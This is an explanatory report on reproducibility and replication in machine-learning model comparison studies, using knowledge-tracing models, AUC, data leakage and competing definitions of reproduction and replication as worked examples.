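# Replication and reproducibility of machine-learning comparison studies

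## What a model comparison study is

A model comparison study is an experiment that gives several machine-learning models the same task and measures which does it best. A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to do its task, such as reading handwritten digits or predicting which students will leave a course early. Researchers can rarely tell from theory which model will do better on a given problem, so they test the models against each other. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) describes model comparison as the standard method of identifying the best model for a task, and much of the field's claimed progress is based on such comparisons.

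They also give an exact definition, in which a model comparison takes a set of programs C and identifies the subset S that performs a task T better, according to a performance measure P, after learning from the same experience E. They add that a clear winner should be significantly better than the previous best model, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Their example is MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues reported that a convolutional neural network, which scans an image for local patterns, classified these digits better than a dense network, which is not designed around local patterns. Here C contains the two networks, T is naming the digit, P is the share of wrong labels, and E is the set of training images.

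A repeat study tests a result like this by redoing all or part of the work, on the original data (a reproduction) or on new data (a replication).

### Two prediction tasks from education

Educational data mining (EDM) is the study of data from learning software and online courses, and it has its own yearly conference. Two prediction tasks are common in the field. One is predicting whether a student enrolled in a massive open online course (MOOC) will drop out before the end. Models for this task rely mostly on logs of what students click, watch and submit, and they may use only information a teacher would have in time to step in. For example, Brooks and Thompson explain in *Predictive Modelling in Teaching and Learning* that a midterm grade may predict the final grade well, but should not be used in a model meant to trigger help before the midterm.

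The other task is knowledge tracing, which researchers have worked on since the 1990s. A model uses a student's earlier answers to predict whether the student will get the next question right, and tutoring software can use the prediction to choose what to give the student next.

### From the data to a trained model

The knowledge-tracing comparison in *pyKT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows all the steps. It tested ten models on seven data sets, but two of them, DKT and AKT, are enough for this example. DKT, from 2015, was the first model to apply deep neural networks to knowledge tracing. AKT, from 2020, takes into account how long ago each earlier answer came.

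One of the data sets, ASSISTments2009, contains students' answers to mathematics exercises on a free tutoring website from the 2009–2010 school year. It originally had 346,860 answers to 26,688 questions. Liu and colleagues removed incomplete records and students with fewer than three answers, among other cleaning steps, which left 337,415 answers. They set aside a random 20% of the students as test data and divided the other 80% into five equal parts, or folds, four for training and one for validation. Because they split the data by student, no student's answers appeared in both the training data and the test data.

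The model learns from the training data. A good score on those data means very little, because a sufficiently complex model can memorise the examples. Researchers use the validation data to choose between versions of a model, and the test data to make the final measurement on cases they did not use for training or choosing.

*Dataset splitting*, from the University of Cambridge, uses a teaching example to show why choosing a model's settings requires separate data. A researcher has 1,000 items, trains on 900 and tests on 100. An existing method A gets 68% right and the researcher's own method B gets 64%, a gap of four items. If the researcher keeps changing a setting of B and retesting until B passes 68%, the final setting may just happen to suit those 100 items. *Dataset splitting* advises using the test data only once, if possible. Repeated testing is one form of data leakage, in which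 a model receives information, in training or in prediction, that it would not have in real use, and its score comes out too high.

A random split is also not always appropriate, because schools usually build a model on past students and apply it to the next intake. Brooks and Thompson recommend training on one year's data and testing on the following year's, since a course can change in between.

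After dividing the data, researchers tune each model's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. Training itself finds the model's weights, the internal numbers that turn an input into a prediction. One hyperparameter, the learning rate, controls how far the weights move at each step. Liu and colleagues allowed three learning rates for every model (0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001) and four rates of dropout, which here means randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Other settings differed by model. An automatic search tried combinations and kept the one with the best validation score. It stopped once it had tried more than 200 combinations and the last 50 had brought no improvement.

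Every trial in that search is a training run, which involves chance. Neural network training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. The seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, fixes these choices, so the same seed gives the same run if everything else stays the same. Liu and colleagues used two seeds, 42 and 3407, and listed them in the search space with the learning rates.

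The five folds are for k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts and trains a model k times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it. Every item is used for scoring exactly once, and each model still trains on most of the data. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, calls ten folds arguably the standard.

A study can use cross-validation for the whole evaluation, or use it only for tuning and get the final score from a separate held-out test set. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses a typical version of the second approach for the existing models in its comparison. It splits the data 80/20 with seed 42, chooses the hyperparameters by ten-fold cross-validation on the 80%, retrains on the full 80% with the chosen settings, and evaluates once on the remaining 20%.

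The held-out set is worth keeping because cross-validation, as Lones points out, is good at showing how well a kind of model suits a problem but much less good at rating one particular trained model. The trained model with the best fold score out of ten may just have been tested on the easiest fold. The scores from different folds are also not independent, because the training sets overlap. With five folds, any two of them share three quarters of their data. *Julearn* (2024) presents a software library for such evaluations, which includes a t-test (a common test of whether two averages differ) corrected for this overlap.

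### AUC and the table of results

The measure P in this comparison is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Despite the name, no curve is needed to understand it. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and Google's *ROC and AUC* explains it the same way, with spam and legitimate email as the two kinds of case. In knowledge tracing a positive case is a right answer. Suppose a model makes these predictions for five students:

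| Student | Predicted chance of a right answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | right |
| Ben | 0.8 | right |
| Chloe | 0.6 | wrong |
| Dev | 0.5 | right |
| Ella | 0.3 | wrong |

Three students answered correctly and two did not, which makes six pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Ana and Ben each rank above both Chloe and Ella, so four pairs are in the correct order. Dev ranks above Ella but below Chloe, which brings the total to five. The AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

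AUC is more useful than accuracy (the share of correct predictions) when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 90% of students finish a course, a model that predicts "will finish" for every student is 90% accurate but useless. Its AUC is 0.5, because it ranks all students equally and ties count as half.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. If we halve all five predictions in the table, the AUC stays at 0.83, although the model would now give Ana, who answered correctly, less than an even chance of doing so. In *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek (2015) concluded that EDM researchers should use AUC more critically. Researchers can compute AUC over all the answers pooled together, or compute it for each student or each skill and take the average. Pelánek showed in *Measuring Predictive Performance of User Models* that these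 methods have different properties, so the "AUC" reported in two papers can refer to slightly different quantities.

Liu and colleagues averaged each model's AUC over the five folds. Part of their table, for DKT, AKT and a third model called SAKT, looks like this:

| Model | ASSISTments2009 | ASSISTments2015 | Algebra2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.7541 | 0.7271 | 0.8149 |
| SAKT | 0.7246 | 0.7114 | 0.7880 |
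| AKT | 0.7853 | 0.7281 | 0.8306 |

The claim "AKT beats DKT" is based on such numbers. The full table has eleven columns because the team scored four of the data sets in two ways. AKT was significantly better than DKT in ten columns and significantly worse in one. The winning margins vary widely. The margin is 0.031 on ASSISTments2009 but 0.001 on ASSISTments2015, which is statistically significant but would hardly matter to a teacher.

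DKT serves as a baseline here, the existing or simpler model against which a newer one is compared. A comparison needs baselines because what counts as a good score depends on the task. An AUC of 0.75 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, recommend always including a simple, well-known baseline, and in most cases a random one as well. Newer models can fall short of a good baseline. SAKT came out four years after DKT but scores lower in all three columns, and Liu and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested could not beat DKT.

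### Why the claim is harder to repeat than a score

A second team can check a single score by rebuilding one model and its evaluation, but to check that model A beats model B, it has to rebuild both models, their evaluation, and the conditions that made the comparison fair. The claim is about the difference between the models, so anything that helps or hurts only one of them will change that difference.

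Before running their own tests, Liu and colleagues collected the AUCs that earlier papers had reported for DKT and AKT on ASSISTments2009. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.821 for DKT and from 0.747 to 0.835 for AKT. Each range is about 0.09 wide, nearly three times the gap between the models when a single team ran both under the same rules. Someone who compared AKT's lowest published score with DKT's highest would conclude that DKT is much better. Liu and colleagues blame this variation on the lack of agreed procedures for training and evaluation.

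Lones warns against the same shortcut, in which a paper cites an earlier accuracy of 94%, reports 95% and declares the new model better. The two figures may come from different partitions of the data, or one model may have been tuned carefully and the other left at its default settings. He advises implementing all the models afresh, tuning each to the same degree, evaluating each several times and then applying a statistical test. A team repeating the comparison has to do all of this for every row of the table that the claim depends on.

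According to Gundersen and colleagues, a fair comparison gives every model the same resources (including tuning and computing budget), uses a set-up that favours none of them, and avoids substandard baselines. Eimer and colleagues want the range of settings searched and the search budget to be the same for all methods, with a stated reason for any exception.

A paper may report a departure from this procedure in a footnote. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* evaluated its baselines using the split, tuning and held-out test described above. According to a footnote, the new model needed no cross-validation and was evaluated on the complete data set. The scores therefore rest on different portions of the data, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone how much of a gap between them comes from that difference.

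Researchers who treat all models alike must still make other choices, some of which can change the result. In *Impact of Methodological Choices on the Evaluation of Student Models*, Effenberger and Pelánek ran six models that predict how long students take to solve programming exercises, and varied the performance measure, the filtering of the data and the form of cross-validation. They note that such choices can significantly affect an experiment but get little attention in published research.

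Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings of models replicate surprisingly well while their scores do not. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of the same size, from noisy web material. They trained the leading ImageNet designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. This makes sense if changing the data makes the task harder or easier for all models at once, because every score can then change while the order stays the same. But a ranking can still be wrong if one model was tuned better than another or was trained on leaked test data. Hardt does not extend the finding to today's large language models, whose makers train them on different and largely unknown data. A worse model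 may rank higher simply because it has seen more material resembling the test.

The scope of the claim also matters. Eimer and colleagues object to the hypothesis "our method is better" because "better" can mean many things, and they ask researchers to specify where, how and why a method works. The claim that AKT leads on ASSISTments2009 covers one data set and one measure, whereas the claim that AKT is the better knowledge-tracing model extends to students and questions that nobody has tested yet. A second team could confirm the first claim and refute the other. In dropout prediction, even narrow claims are difficult to compare across papers because, as Brooks and Thompson observe, different groups have used different data sets, outcomes and approaches.

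Anyone who wants to check such a result therefore has to decide what counts as repeating the comparison, and then identify the obstacles to repeating it. The third, empirical question is how often the original winner won again when researchers repeated comparisons.

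## Reproducibility and replicability: the competing definitions

Reproducibility and replicability both refer to checking a study by repeating it, but scientists use the words in contradictory ways. Barba reviewed their use across many disciplines in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018). In some disciplines, reproducing a result means running the original code on the original data, and replicating it means collecting new data. Others reverse the two meanings, and still others treat the words as synonyms.

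Suppose a paper reports that a second team "replicated" the finding that AKT beats DKT at knowledge tracing. Unless the paper defines the term, readers can't tell whether the team reran the original program, wrote its own program for the same students' answers, or tested both models on new students. A successful rerun establishes only that the program yields the published numbers. The program may still contain an error that favours AKT, and AKT may still lose on other students. *Reproducible Research in Computational Science* (Peng, 2011) likewise warns that an analysis can be reproducible and still be wrong.

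### How the words changed places

The term "reproducible research" goes back to Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford. In 1992 he and Karrenbach proposed electronic documents in which every figure had a button that recalculated it from its data, parameters and programs. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) recounts their claim that a clerk could now judge reproducibility, which had previously taken an expert. *Sustainable computational science*, an article about the journal ReScience, follows Claerbout's usage. Reproducing means running the same software on the same input and getting the same results, which verifies that the original authors recorded their computation correctly. Replicating means writing new software from the published description and getting results that are similar enough. The article's writers do not all agree on this terminology.

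Laboratory scientists used "reproducibility" for results obtained under changed conditions, whereas Claerbout used it for results obtained with nothing changed. A chemistry textbook that Plesser quotes describes a student who measures the same solution five times in quick succession with the same glassware. The spread of the five results shows the method's repeatability. If different people take the measurements in different laboratories with different glassware, the spread shows its reproducibility. In 2009 Chris Drummond argued that machine learning should adopt the laboratory meaning, and according to *Replicability or reproducibility?* many authors in computational modelling then swapped the meanings of "replicability" and "reproducibility".

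The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has used both versions. It awards badges to papers whose results another team has obtained again, and its definitions depend on whose artifacts (programs, scripts and data sets) that team used. In 2016, ACM used "replicability" for a different team getting the result with the authors' artifacts, and "reproducibility" for a different team getting it with artifacts developed completely independently. It swapped the definitions in 2020, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives consistency with other sciences as the reason. The "Results Reproduced" badge now means a repeat with the authors' artifacts, and "Results Replicated" means a repeat with independent ones.

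ACM did not change the badges on older papers, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means the same thing as a "Results Reproduced" badge today. Readers need the version number on the badge to tell which definition applies.

### Three other definitions

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, divide the terms by data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. The committee got there by way of four questions about a result:

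1. Have the researchers laid out their data and analysis clearly enough for someone to check them?
2. If someone does check, do the data and analysis support the result?
3. Does the result appear again in the same study context?
4. Does it appear in a broader set of contexts?

The first two questions concern reproducibility and require no new data or code. The third concerns replicability and requires a new study that follows the original methods as closely as possible. If the result also appears in other populations or contexts, the National Academies committee calls it generalizable. The committee often expects a reproduction to match the original numbers almost bit for bit, while a replication need only be consistent with the original result within the uncertainty of the system under study.

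Peng also separates old data from new, but he focuses mainly on what authors release. He regards replication as the ultimate standard for a scientific claim, though often out of reach. For example, repeating the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a vast survey of the northern sky, would take enormous resources. His minimum standard for such cases is reproducibility, which requires authors to make their data and code available so that others can analyse the same data again. He describes a spectrum that starts with a publication alone and continues through published code, then code and data, then linked and executable code and data, up to full replication.

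A study can meet Peng's standard before anyone has rerun it, but an ACM badge requires another team to have obtained the results. Far fewer studies may meet the second requirement. At *Biostatistics*, where Peng was an associate editor, authors could ask the journal to run their code on their data. In the policy's first two years, 21 of 125 articles earned a mark for shared data, shared code or a successful rerun, and only five earned the mark for a rerun.

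*What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) sets aside the dispute over the two words and distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility is the ability to repeat the same procedures as exactly as possible, with the same data and tools, and get the same results. Results reproducibility, which many people call replication, means that a new study following the same methods corroborates the earlier results. Inferential reproducibility means that researchers draw conclusions of similar strength from a replication or a reanalysis. It is a separate kind because two people can draw different conclusions from identical results. For example, one might consider AKT's lead of 0.001 on ASSISTments2015 a win, and another might call it a tie.

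Plesser hoped the field would adopt these terms widely, but the older words are still used with incompatible meanings. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, for example, defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies, which is nearly the opposite of the National Academies' meaning.

### New code for the original data

The definitions differ on how to classify a common kind of repeat study, in which a second team uses the original data but writes its own code.

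| Source | What to call new code on the original data |
|---|---|
| *Sustainable computational science* | Replication, because the software is new |
| National Academies | Strictly neither: reproducibility requires the same code, and replicability requires new data |
| Peng | Not full replication, because the data are the same |
| Goodman and colleagues, as Plesser applies them | Results reproducibility |
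| ACM, current version | Unclear: the data are old artifacts and the code is a new one |

The wording of the badges partly clarifies the ACM case. FSE, a software-engineering conference, tells its artifact reviewers that "Reproduced" is for results obtained "using, in part" what the original authors provided, and "Replicated" is for results obtained without any of the authors' artifacts. New code run on data that the authors supplied would therefore earn "Reproduced". But many comparison studies use public data sets that someone else collected, such as ASSISTments2009. A team that downloads those data from the public source and writes its own code has used nothing from the authors, so the same work could earn "Replicated".

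Specialists also have trouble using these terms consistently. Patil, Peng and Leek formally defined them in 2016, then discussed a study whose published code was incomplete or incorrect. They wrote that an independent group had engineered new code that "reproduced" the original results, but had to add that this differed from their own definition of reproducibility, as Plesser points out.

A more practical approach is to list what changed. *PRIMAD-LID* (Aloqalaa, Soiland-Reyes and Goble, 2026) extends a 2016 model that divides a computational study into six parts: platform, research objective, implementation, method, actor and data. Researchers describing a repeat study state which parts stayed fixed and which varied. Changing the implementation is called "re-coding", and changing the actor has a separate label, so a second team that writes its own code has changed two of the six parts. This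 description is precise but longer than most papers will include.

### Gundersen's types and degrees

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed the existing definitions and traced part of the confusion to the word "result", which can mean either the raw output of an experiment or the conclusion drawn from it. He calls an experiment reproducible if an independent team can repeat it and reach the same conclusions using whatever documentation the original team shared, which can include text, code and data. He does not distinguish reproducibility from replicability, but classifies each repeat study by the documentation it used and by how closely its result matches the original.

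There are four types of documentation:

| Type | What the original authors shared | What the second team has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Text | Code and data |
| R2 Code | Text and code | Data |
| R3 Data | Text and data | Code |
| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data | Neither |

New code on the original data, which the National Academies' definitions leave out, is R3. More sharing makes a repeat study easier, but Gundersen argues that less sharing makes a success more informative. An R4 success supports the hypothesis for one program on one data set, while an R1 success shows that the conclusion depends on neither. This doesn't justify withholding anything, because a team that has everything can still rewrite one part and check whether the conclusion still holds. A team that has only the paper and fails can't easily tell whether the claim is false or the description left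 something out, and Gundersen himself calls written language a poor replacement for code.

The second classification has three degrees. An experiment is outcome reproducible (O) if the repeat produces the same raw output. It is analysis reproducible (A) if the output differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. It is interpretation reproducible (I) if a different analysis supports that conclusion. Gundersen puts the letter before the type. OR4 therefore means the same output from the original text, code and data, and IR1 means the same conclusion from a different analysis by a team that had only the text.

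Gundersen and colleagues apply the scheme to the MNIST comparison of 1998, in which LeCun and colleagues found that a convolutional network recognized handwritten digits better than a dense one. The paper and the images are public, but the code is not. A second team therefore has to program both networks itself, so its repeat counts as R3 whatever the result.

The outcome here is the list of labels that the networks give to the test images. For OR3, every image would have to receive the same label as in 1998, even where that label was wrong. This is much stricter than matching an error rate. Two networks that each mislabel 100 of 10,000 images both have a 1% error rate, but they may mislabel different images. Nobody can check whether a rerun meets OR3, because LeCun and colleagues did not publish the labels. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 4% of AI studies shared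 their outcomes.

For AR3, the team computes what the original paper computed, the error rate and its uncertainty. The labels will differ, since the code is new and the team may not have the kind of server that LeCun and colleagues used. If the convolutional network is again significantly better, the experiment is analysis reproducible. However, the 1998 paper gives an estimate of uncertainty but does not describe exactly how the researchers made it, so the team has to guess at part of the analysis it is supposed to repeat.

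For IR3, the team analyses its output differently, for example by replacing the error rate with the F1-score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. If the convolutional network is significantly better on this measure too, the original conclusion stands. If researchers cannot agree on how to interpret an analysis, Gundersen considers the hypothesis neither supported nor refuted until someone runs new experiments.

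For model comparisons, A and I are usually the degrees that matter, since the claim is about which model is better. Gundersen's scheme leaves out an important kind of test, in which researchers examine the same hypothesis with a deliberately different experiment. Psychologists call this conceptual replication, but Gundersen calls it corroboration and does not count it as reproduction.

### What machine-learning researchers study as "reproducibility"

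Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, looked at how the field uses the words in practice. They did not send out a questionnaire. They reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them by hand according to their main concern:

| Topic | Main concern | Share of papers |
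|---|---|---|
| Model selection | How to decide reliably which of two or more models is better | 19.8% |
| Reproducibility | Whether another team gets the results with the authors' code and data | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Whether another team gets them with different code, different data or both | 15.8% |
| Meta and incentives | What encourages or discourages rigorous work | 13.9% |
| Repeatability | Whether the authors can get their own results again | 12.9% |
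| Maintainability | Whether the results survive as people, code and data change over time | 12.9% |
| Adaptability | Whether the original code gives similar results on new data | 4.0% |
| Label and data quality | Whether the labelling process is consistent and accurate | 4.0% |

The three topics that carry the traditional names account for only 46 of the 101 papers. The largest group addresses the central problem of a comparison study, how to tell which model is better, and these papers need not repeat an earlier experiment. A search for "reproducibility" in machine learning will therefore find many papers on statistical tests and benchmarks, but few in which a second team tests an old claim on new data.

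The categories reflect one team's judgement, and other readers might sort some papers differently. The boundaries between categories are also somewhat unclear. Raff and colleagues define adaptability in their table as the original authors applying their code to new data, but in the text as a different team doing so. They also use "replicability" for studies that run new code on the original data as well as for studies that change both the code and the data.

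### The terms used from here on

In this report, a reproduction uses the original data and a replication uses new data. A reproduction may run the original code or new code. It is an independent reproduction if the second team wrote the code itself.

This report follows Peng and the National Academies in distinguishing reproduction from replication by whether the data are new, but it also counts new code on old data as reproduction. New code can expose a programming error or a gap in the paper's description, but only new data can show whether the winning model also wins elsewhere. A team that rebuilds the two networks of 1998 and trains them on MNIST is doing an independent reproduction. If it collects fresh handwriting and tests the claim on that, it is doing a replication. Where researchers use these words differently, the report gives their meaning alongside.

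## Exact, direct and conceptual replication

A team that replicates a comparison on new data must decide how much of the original procedure to keep. Psychologists call a replication direct if it stays as close to that procedure as possible, and conceptual if it tests the same claim with a deliberately different procedure. "Exact replication" is the ideal of changing nothing, though many authors use it as a synonym for direct replication.

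The distinction grew out of one the psychologist David Lykken drew in 1968 between three kinds of replication. A literal replication duplicates everything about a study, an operational replication follows only the written method, and in a constructive replication the second researcher is given only the claim and devises a new method. Lykken's example was a study reporting that psychiatric patients who see frogs in inkblots are more likely to have eating disorders. The original researcher looked for eating problems in the patients' notes. An operational replication would search the notes at another hospital, while a constructive one might measure how much the patients eat.

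Stefan Schmidt later reduced these three kinds to "direct" and "conceptual", and psychologists largely adopted his version, as Earp and Trafimow explain in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (2015). Other schemes are much more detailed. The encyclopedia entry *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* mentions a 2010 survey of published classifications that together contain more than 79 types.

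### What each kind can show

A direct replication tests whether a result recurs. New data from the same source can show that the first result was a fluke of the people or data sampled. A failed replication can also reveal that the result depended on something the original method left out. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to add, failed when people repeated the demonstration without his trainer in view, and nobody had listed the trainer's presence as part of the method.

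A conceptual replication tests whether the claim holds more widely. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Conceptual replication*, the purpose is often to find the conditions that limit an effect. A success shows that the result does not depend on one laboratory's materials or one way of measuring. A failure is harder to interpret, because anyone who believes the original claim can blame the changes, such as a poor new measure or participants who were too different. If researchers always respond this way, conceptual replications can support the claim but never count against it.

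In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) propose calling a study a replication if any outcome would count as diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim. By this standard, a team that would dismiss a failure to reproduce the earlier result is not running a replication, however closely it copies the method.

Some psychologists nevertheless consider conceptual replication the better kind, for reasons described in *Kinds of Replication* (Derksen and Morawski, 2022). Psychological theories are about mental processes, and the resulting behaviour varies with culture, period and situation. The same experimental treatment may therefore have a different effect in another place or decade, so a failed direct replication does not refute the theory. But if a change of setting can excuse every failure, the original result is also weak evidence about any other setting.

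### The dispute over the distinction

In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, the philosopher Uljana Feest (2019) argues that direct and conceptual replication both do less than their supporters believe. Her main example is the Mozart effect, the claim that listening to Mozart improves people's reasoning. Suppose researchers play a fast piece by Mozart in a major key, and test scores rise. The cause could be Mozart, the key or the speed. The researchers do not know which description of the music is relevant, a problem Feest calls conceptual scope. If they credit Mozart when the key raised the scores, they have made a systematic error, which will recur each time they repeat the experiment. Direct replication protects only against random error. It can show that there is an effect but not what kind of effect it is.

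A conceptual replication of the Mozart effect might use another piece by Mozart or another test of reasoning. Feest objects that to treat the second experiment as a test of the same effect, researchers must already assume that both experiments capture the same thing, which is what they are trying to find out. She would rather they look for systematic errors directly, which she calls exploration. The Mozart effect lost support in roughly this way. Critics who measured reasoning differently did not find it, and Frances Rauscher, who had led the first study in 1993, narrowed her claim to the kind of spatial reasoning that her original test measured. Another critic suggested that upbeat music simply puts people in a good mood.

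Feest's point about systematic error applies to model comparisons too. If AKT beats DKT, AKT's designers may credit its use of the timing of earlier answers. But the two models differ in other ways, and direct replications would show the same lead whichever difference caused it. To find out whether timing was responsible, researchers would have to remove that feature and test AKT again. Feest's charge that conceptual replication begs the question is less convincing. A team can assume that two tests measure the same thing and then discover that they do not, as happened with the Mozart effect. The work of Rauscher's critics also looks very much like conceptual replication under another name.

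Another philosopher, Edouard Machery, rejects the distinction. In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), he divides an experiment into four kinds of component: the units under study (usually people), the treatments, the measurements and the settings. Researchers treat a component as a random factor if they sample it and want to generalize to the population it came from, and as a fixed factor if their claim covers only what they used. Machery discusses a study that gave 60 people 15 probability problems. The problems are a sample, like the people, because the researchers wanted to learn about such problems in general.

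On this "resampling account", a replication draws a new sample of one or more random factors to test whether the original experiment reliably gives the same result. An extension changes a fixed factor, or samples from a different population, to test how widely the finding applies. Sampling new problems and sampling new people therefore both count as replication, although the usual vocabulary calls the first conceptual and the second direct. Machery concludes that the idea of conceptual replication is confused and that psychologists should stop arguing about which kind is better.

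His account is useful for model comparisons because researchers using it must state the scope of their claim. In a comparison of AKT with DKT, the students are a random factor and the two models are fixed. The data set, ASSISTments2009, is fixed if the claim is about that data set alone, but it is a sample of one if the claim is about online mathematics exercises in general.

Machery's critics doubt that he has removed the distinction. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that his account differs little from existing ones on what replications are for, and is too restrictive about what researchers may generalize from them. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, calls the account a misleading "semantic shift". The new name does not solve the practical problem, because researchers can blame a failed extension on the changes as easily as they could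 with a failed conceptual replication.

The philosopher Hudson defends the distinction against Feest and Machery, but divides conceptual replication into two kinds. An experimental replication keeps the variables of the original study but produces or measures them differently. A conceptual replication, in Hudson's narrower sense, changes the variables and keeps only the theoretical idea. Take an experiment in which people time rats in a maze after hearing that some are bright and others dull. The rats do not differ, but the observers record faster times for the "bright" ones. Repeating this with another strain of rats would be an experimental replication. A conceptual replication could test the same idea, that expectations distort observation, by telling observers that volunteers had taken caffeine when they had not, and checking whether the observers record faster heartbeats.

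Hudson replies to Feest that researchers looking for systematic errors also need replication, because they cannot study the cause of a result unless it recurs reliably. Hudson adds that assuming two experiments test the same effect is harmless if the researchers state the assumption beforehand, since the results may prove it wrong. Hudson argues against Machery that real populations are never defined precisely. If next year's students differ slightly from this year's, a strict reading of Machery's resampling account makes every repeat study an extension rather than a replication.

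These are good answers, but Hudson's own boundary is also unclear. Hudson accepts that researchers need a theory to tell whether they have changed a variable or only how they measure it, and claims that one model outperforms another often come without such a theory. For example, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which retests earlier findings about the training of language models, cites Hudson and describes its aim as conceptual replication because it trains a newer kind of model than the earlier papers did. Yet it follows their procedures as closely as possible and even reuses the original code to create harmful training data for one experiment, so by Hudson's definitions it is probably an experimental replication.

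### Rerunning the same program

Feest points out that no two experiments on people can be identical, since at the very least they happen at different times. But a team that runs the same code on the same data, with the same seed and equipment, can often get the same numbers to the last digit. This is a reproduction, but it is closer to the ideal of exact replication than any psychology experiment can be.

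Hosted language models, which run on a company's servers, are an exception. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers cannot make such a model generate identical output twice. The paper reports a rerun of an old experiment in which models played games. The models generated new games, so the rerun was a replication on fresh data.

An identical rerun proves little, because it repeats the original's mistakes, including any data leakage.

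Drummond (2009) argued in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* that machine-learning researchers should not put much effort into making exact reruns possible. "Replicability" in the title means an exact rerun. He was responding to proposals that authors should share the full code of their experiments.

Drummond uses the speed of light to argue that a second experiment adds more support the more it differs from the first. In 1671 Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and he inferred that light takes time to travel. Many scientists preferred explanations based on Jupiter's own orbit. Most changed their minds only after 1729, when Bradley reached the same conclusion from a different observation, small shifts in the apparent positions of stars. On Drummond's view, an exact rerun adds the least support. It can confirm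 that the authors did what they reported, but he regards that as policing and doubts that fraud is common enough to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

In an online discussion of the paper, Tom Fawcett asked for an example from machine learning, and Drummond gave the idea that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. He wrote that rerunning an early experiment would add no support for this idea, whereas trying other algorithms and data sets would. Soeren Sonnenburg, one of the researchers whose proposal Drummond had criticized, replied that he often had a hard time even getting published results again. That is a serious problem because readers cannot tell how the published numbers were obtained if the original code and data do not produce them.

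In *Reproducible Research*, Peng (2012) answered a later version of Drummond's argument. He agreed with much of it, and added that a fraudster can easily make a fraud reproducible. But he drew the opposite conclusion, because people who want to challenge a finding need its code and data.

A study of suicide risk supports both Drummond and Peng. According to *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024), Just and colleagues reported in 2017 that a model could identify suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy. Just and colleagues published their code and part of their data. Verstynen and Kording examined the work and found data leakage. Cases that were supposed to be held out for testing had been used to choose the features, the measurements that the model used. This made the 91% figure far too high, and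 the discovery eventually led to the paper's retraction. Rerunning the code without inspecting it would presumably have produced the same 91%. Drummond is therefore right that rerunning a program is a weak test, but sharing the program lets others inspect it, which can be a strong test.

Sharing also lets a second team run further tests. Once its rerun matches the published numbers, the team can change one part of the experiment and attribute any difference in the result to that change.

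### The framework of Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar

Desai and colleagues adapt these ideas to machine learning and order five kinds of check from the least to the most rigorous:

| Type | Who does it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The original team | Nothing |
| Dependent reproducibility | Another team | Nothing, but the team checks that the original code and data do what the paper describes |
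| Independent reproducibility | Another team | The team rebuilds the experiment from the published description |
| Direct replicability | Another team | The implementation, for example the data set or the statistical method |
| Conceptual replicability | Another team | The design of the experiment, so that only the hypothesis stays the same |

An outside team that reruns the code without checking it achieves only "external repeatability", which in their view does not make a result any more trustworthy. Requiring the team to check the code addresses much of Drummond's complaint.

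Conceptual replication can show where a method helps and where it does not, as it did for SMOTE, a popular method for data in which one outcome is rare. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare outcome. Many studies reproduced its benefits, but others with different designs found that discarding some of the common cases sometimes worked better.

The boundary between reproduction and direct replication is less clear than the table suggests. Desai and colleagues count translating a program from TensorFlow to PyTorch, two common software libraries for machine learning, as reproduction because the change is minor. But they count a change of computational tools as direct replication if the team makes it deliberately to test robustness. Two teams could therefore do the same work but have it classified differently because their intentions differed.

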